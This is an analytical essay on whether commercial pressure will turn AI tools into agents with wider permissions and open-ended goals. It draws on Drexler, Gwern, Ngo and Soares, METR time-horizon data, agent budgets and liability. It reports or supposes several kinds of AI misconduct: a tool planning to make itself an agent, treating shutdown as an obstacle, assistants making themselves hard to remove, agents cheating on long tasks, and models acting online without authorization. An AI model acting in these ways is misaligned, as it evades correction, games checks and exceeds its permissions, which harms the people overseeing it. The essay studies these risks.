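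These arguments make a strong case that companies will let AI systems act without approval, but a much weaker case that companies will give them open-ended goals. A self-driving car is an agent by Gwern's standard, but its task ends when the passenger gets out, and Drexler counts it as a service.

### A plan that includes the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong made an argument related to the one about satisficers discussed earlier. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter than any person available. For almost any goal, the best plan could then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might just involve getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

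A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits the tool's own activity, not the content of the plan. He is right, but a person still has to accept the plan. And if the goal is a fast checkout page by five o'clock, the agent the plan creates could also have a goal that ends at five.

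Another commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This is probably the more realistic way for a tool to become an agent. The coding agent's colleagues might let it run tests on Monday, restart a server on Wednesday and publish small changes on Friday, without ever deciding that it should run the website. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are already trying to build agents because customers want them.

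### When nobody can improve on the advice

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo expects the same pressure to reach chief executives. He sees no reason to keep one who can't improve on either an AI system's strategic advice or another system's work in carrying it out. He also expects companies to merge their services for efficiency. People use most of the same mental faculties in most jobs, so if many services need similar abilities, it may be cheaper to put those abilities in one system that can pick up new tasks without retraining.

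Automating a chief executive's job could take an AI system from wider permissions to an open-ended goal, because the job has no natural end date. A company might give the system a series of bounded decisions to make, but it might also give it the chief executive's standing goal.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares suggests that long tasks could produce goal-like behaviour even if nobody asks for a standing goal. He uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it keeps steering toward it whatever gets in the way. Long projects run into many unexpected obstacles, so a system that finishes them reliably has to be good at getting round obstacles. Soares adds that the outcome it steers toward need not be the one its developers trained it for, and that an attempt to shut it down would be one more obstacle.

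According to a review of the post, someone worried about safety may be glad that language models don't pursue distant goals very hard, while an investor sees this as a fault and is paying people to fix it.

The argument supports persistence during a task better than persistence afterwards. An agent that spends a month rebuilding a website has to recover from setbacks along the way, but the job doesn't require it to care about what happens after that month. One commenter pointed out that a language model can adapt its plans to obstacles while still pursuing whatever goal is in the latest prompt, so a person can change its goal by changing the prompt. The reviewer also suggests that an AI system could aim to behave with integrity as well as to finish its task, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Neither possibility is guaranteed, but both are compatible with success on long tasks.

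### Why competition might not favour unified agents

Drexler argues that companies and armies compete for results, such as a designed spacecraft or a proved theorem, and don't need a single self-directed agent to get them. Services, including those that build new services, could deliver the same results. He concludes that the practical incentives to build general agents are "surprisingly weak". The motives he sees are scientific curiosity and a long-standing wish to build humanlike machines.

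He separates tactical decisions from strategic ones when he considers whether competition will force people to hand over control to AI. A missile defence system or a trading program has to respond faster than any person can, so he expects AI to take over many such decisions. Strategy is different because it guides action over months or years. United States nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop, even though it includes plans for an immediate counterstrike. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one by instinct. Leaders who gave up that choice without being sure that the AI shares their preferences would take a growing risk for a shrinking benefit.

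Drexler and Gwern disagree less than they seem to, because Gwern's best examples, such as high-speed trading, are tactical, and Drexler concedes those. Ngo's example of a chief executive is a better test of Drexler's view. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless others force them out, perhaps because more powerful people have lost trust in them. But if rival companies did better without a human chief executive, shareholders, who have the power to force an executive out, could insist on the same change however much the executive wanted to stay.

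A person can also keep the formal right to choose after losing real influence over the choice. A manager who always picks the first of five options delays the decision but barely affects it. Drexler's argument works best when the options involve trade-offs that depend on what people value, since the AI system may not know which option they would prefer. It works less well for a company with one agreed measure of success, such as profit.

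In 2023, after language models had weakened part of his case, Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable than organized groups of services. He attributed interest in such agents to inertia, anthropomorphism and the desire for bragging rights, but he expected people to build general agents anyway. He also wrote that Darwinian pressure can "evoke agentic tendencies" and that AI can evolve quickly. For example, if customers keep the versions of an assistant that make themselves hard to do without, and developers base the next versions on those, the assistants could become better at keeping their position even though no one chose that goal.

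### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. Its task time horizon is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete at a set success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

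To calculate the time horizon, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes people, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. An agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

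Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR (2026) noted in January that its original data gave a slower rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate, from before the November update, with a 95% confidence interval.

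| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, as of October 2026 | 129 days (104 to 158) | 7 times (5 to 11) |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The direction is clear, but the level is much less certain. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and estimated the rest. It considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on that set, which is one reason the November update added longer tasks. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to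 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

Cheating makes an even larger difference. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts it classified as cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. This matters for limits because a customer who looks only at the results of long tasks may be rewarding agents for using means that the task did not allow.

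AI agents score lower on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's time horizon projected from other test scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

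The evidence shows that agents can do longer tasks, though how much longer depends on the kind of work. They don't necessarily run for correspondingly longer. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a 40-hour week of human work in eight hours, so a company could assign longer tasks while keeping its eight-hour cap on running time. The payoff from acquiring resources depends on how long the agent runs rather than how long a person would take to do the same work.

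METR's measure also leaves out the kind of growth an orchestrator can produce. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, the accounting company's thousand daily services never do anything longer than an hour, however fast the company grows.

### How long agents actually run

Anthropic measured running time in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn is the stretch of work between a person's message and the point where the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Turns lengthened smoothly across the release of new models, which suggests that the growth came partly from users trusting the agent with more, not only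 from better models.

Most use was therefore far shorter than the models' time horizons allowed. But the longest turns nearly doubled in length over three months, and researchers have since run agents for much longer, including in the six-day research projects described earlier. Drexler's arithmetic about slow payoffs still applies to the typical 45-second turn, but a six-day run gives an agent time to benefit from many more kinds of resources.

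### Bigger budgets

Spending has grown too, at least where money is plentiful. The OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most run up as much as $23,000 a day each in computing, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, with total use rising rapidly. These are totals for one person's many tasks, so they don't show that the budget for each task has grown as much. OpenAI also pays less for its own models than an outside customer would, and has more reason than most companies to try them.

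A fixed dollar budget, like a fixed token limit, can let an AI do more as models improve. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. A real company would be harder to break into, because the test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave them extra access at the start. But the simulated network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in.

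Suppose a company had set a limit of $200 per task when GPT-5.6 Sol was its best model, partly because tests showed that the model could do nothing dangerous at that price. On this test, that limit would have stopped being protective when the company switched to GPT-6.2 Astra. At the median cost, one day's spending by OpenAI's heaviest user would pay for about 137 such runs. A dollar limit therefore controls what a company spends much better than it controls what its agents can do.

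### Wider permissions and open-ended goals

Anthropic's study offers some evidence that people give agents wider permissions as they get used to them. New users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This is the gradual loosening that Gwern's argument predicts. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, which still limits the agent, though less strictly.

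The companies say that people still make the strategic decisions, which fits Drexler's forecast. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

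This is weak evidence against Ngo's view, however, because he expects people to lose these decisions only once they can't improve on the AI's judgment, and they still can. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If companies keep people in charge only because people are better at choosing what to work on, that reason will disappear when people are no longer better at it. Drexler's stronger claim, that leaders will want to keep their authority even when the AI gives excellent advice, has not had a fair test yet.

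The evidence is weakest for a shift to open-ended goals. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and OpenAI's intern works on well-defined tasks. Tasks have so far grown longer because the jobs are bigger, but those jobs still end. However, these measurements only count tasks, so they would not detect an open-ended goal. If a company gave an orchestrator a standing revenue target, figures like these would show only a lot of short tasks.

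### Reasons to keep limits

Some commercial pressures tighten the limits. Computing costs money, so a company has reason to cap an agent's spending and to prefer a version that does the job with less. Customers also want answers quickly. Drexler's argument from efficiency relies on these pressures, and they should persist however competitive the market becomes. But they favour short, cheap runs, not narrow permissions, and a company can save time and money by letting an agent change the live website without asking.

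Limits on permissions depend more on what mistakes cost. A company gains from dropping human review when

s > p × L

where s is what the review costs for each action, p is the chance that it would have prevented a serious failure, and L is the loss to the company from such a failure. Suppose a review costs $10, and prevents one failure in every 20,000 changes. If a failure costs the company $100,000, the review is worth only $5 and the company should drop it. If the law also makes the company compensate its customers, so that a failure costs it $400,000, the review is worth $20 and the company should keep it.

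Liability can therefore make a company keep a limit that it would otherwise drop, but a better agent can give the company reason to drop it again. Once reviews prevent only one failure in 100,000 changes, each review is worth $4 even with the higher liability. Dropping the reviews would then be reasonable if the failures stayed the same size. But a more capable agent with wider permissions might fail less often and do far more damage when it does, and a company that has never seen such a failure is likely to underestimate L. Gwern lists law, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together among the things that could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the commercial pressure to remain.

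Security concerns have already led AI companies to tighten permissions. In October 2026, after its models had acted on real websites without authorization, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused its most advanced training when a research model got online, and now runs that training without live internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Both companies accepted these restrictions despite intense competition, which counts against the idea that limits can only loosen. Their agents were taking on longer tasks at the time, so permissions can tighten even as tasks get longer.

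However, the restrictions followed failures, and they apply to the companies' own tests and training. An AI company can often test a model on a simulation of the internet, but an agent that a customer pays to book flights or repair a live website needs the real internet. A rival that offers an agent with fewer restrictions may win that customer's contract.
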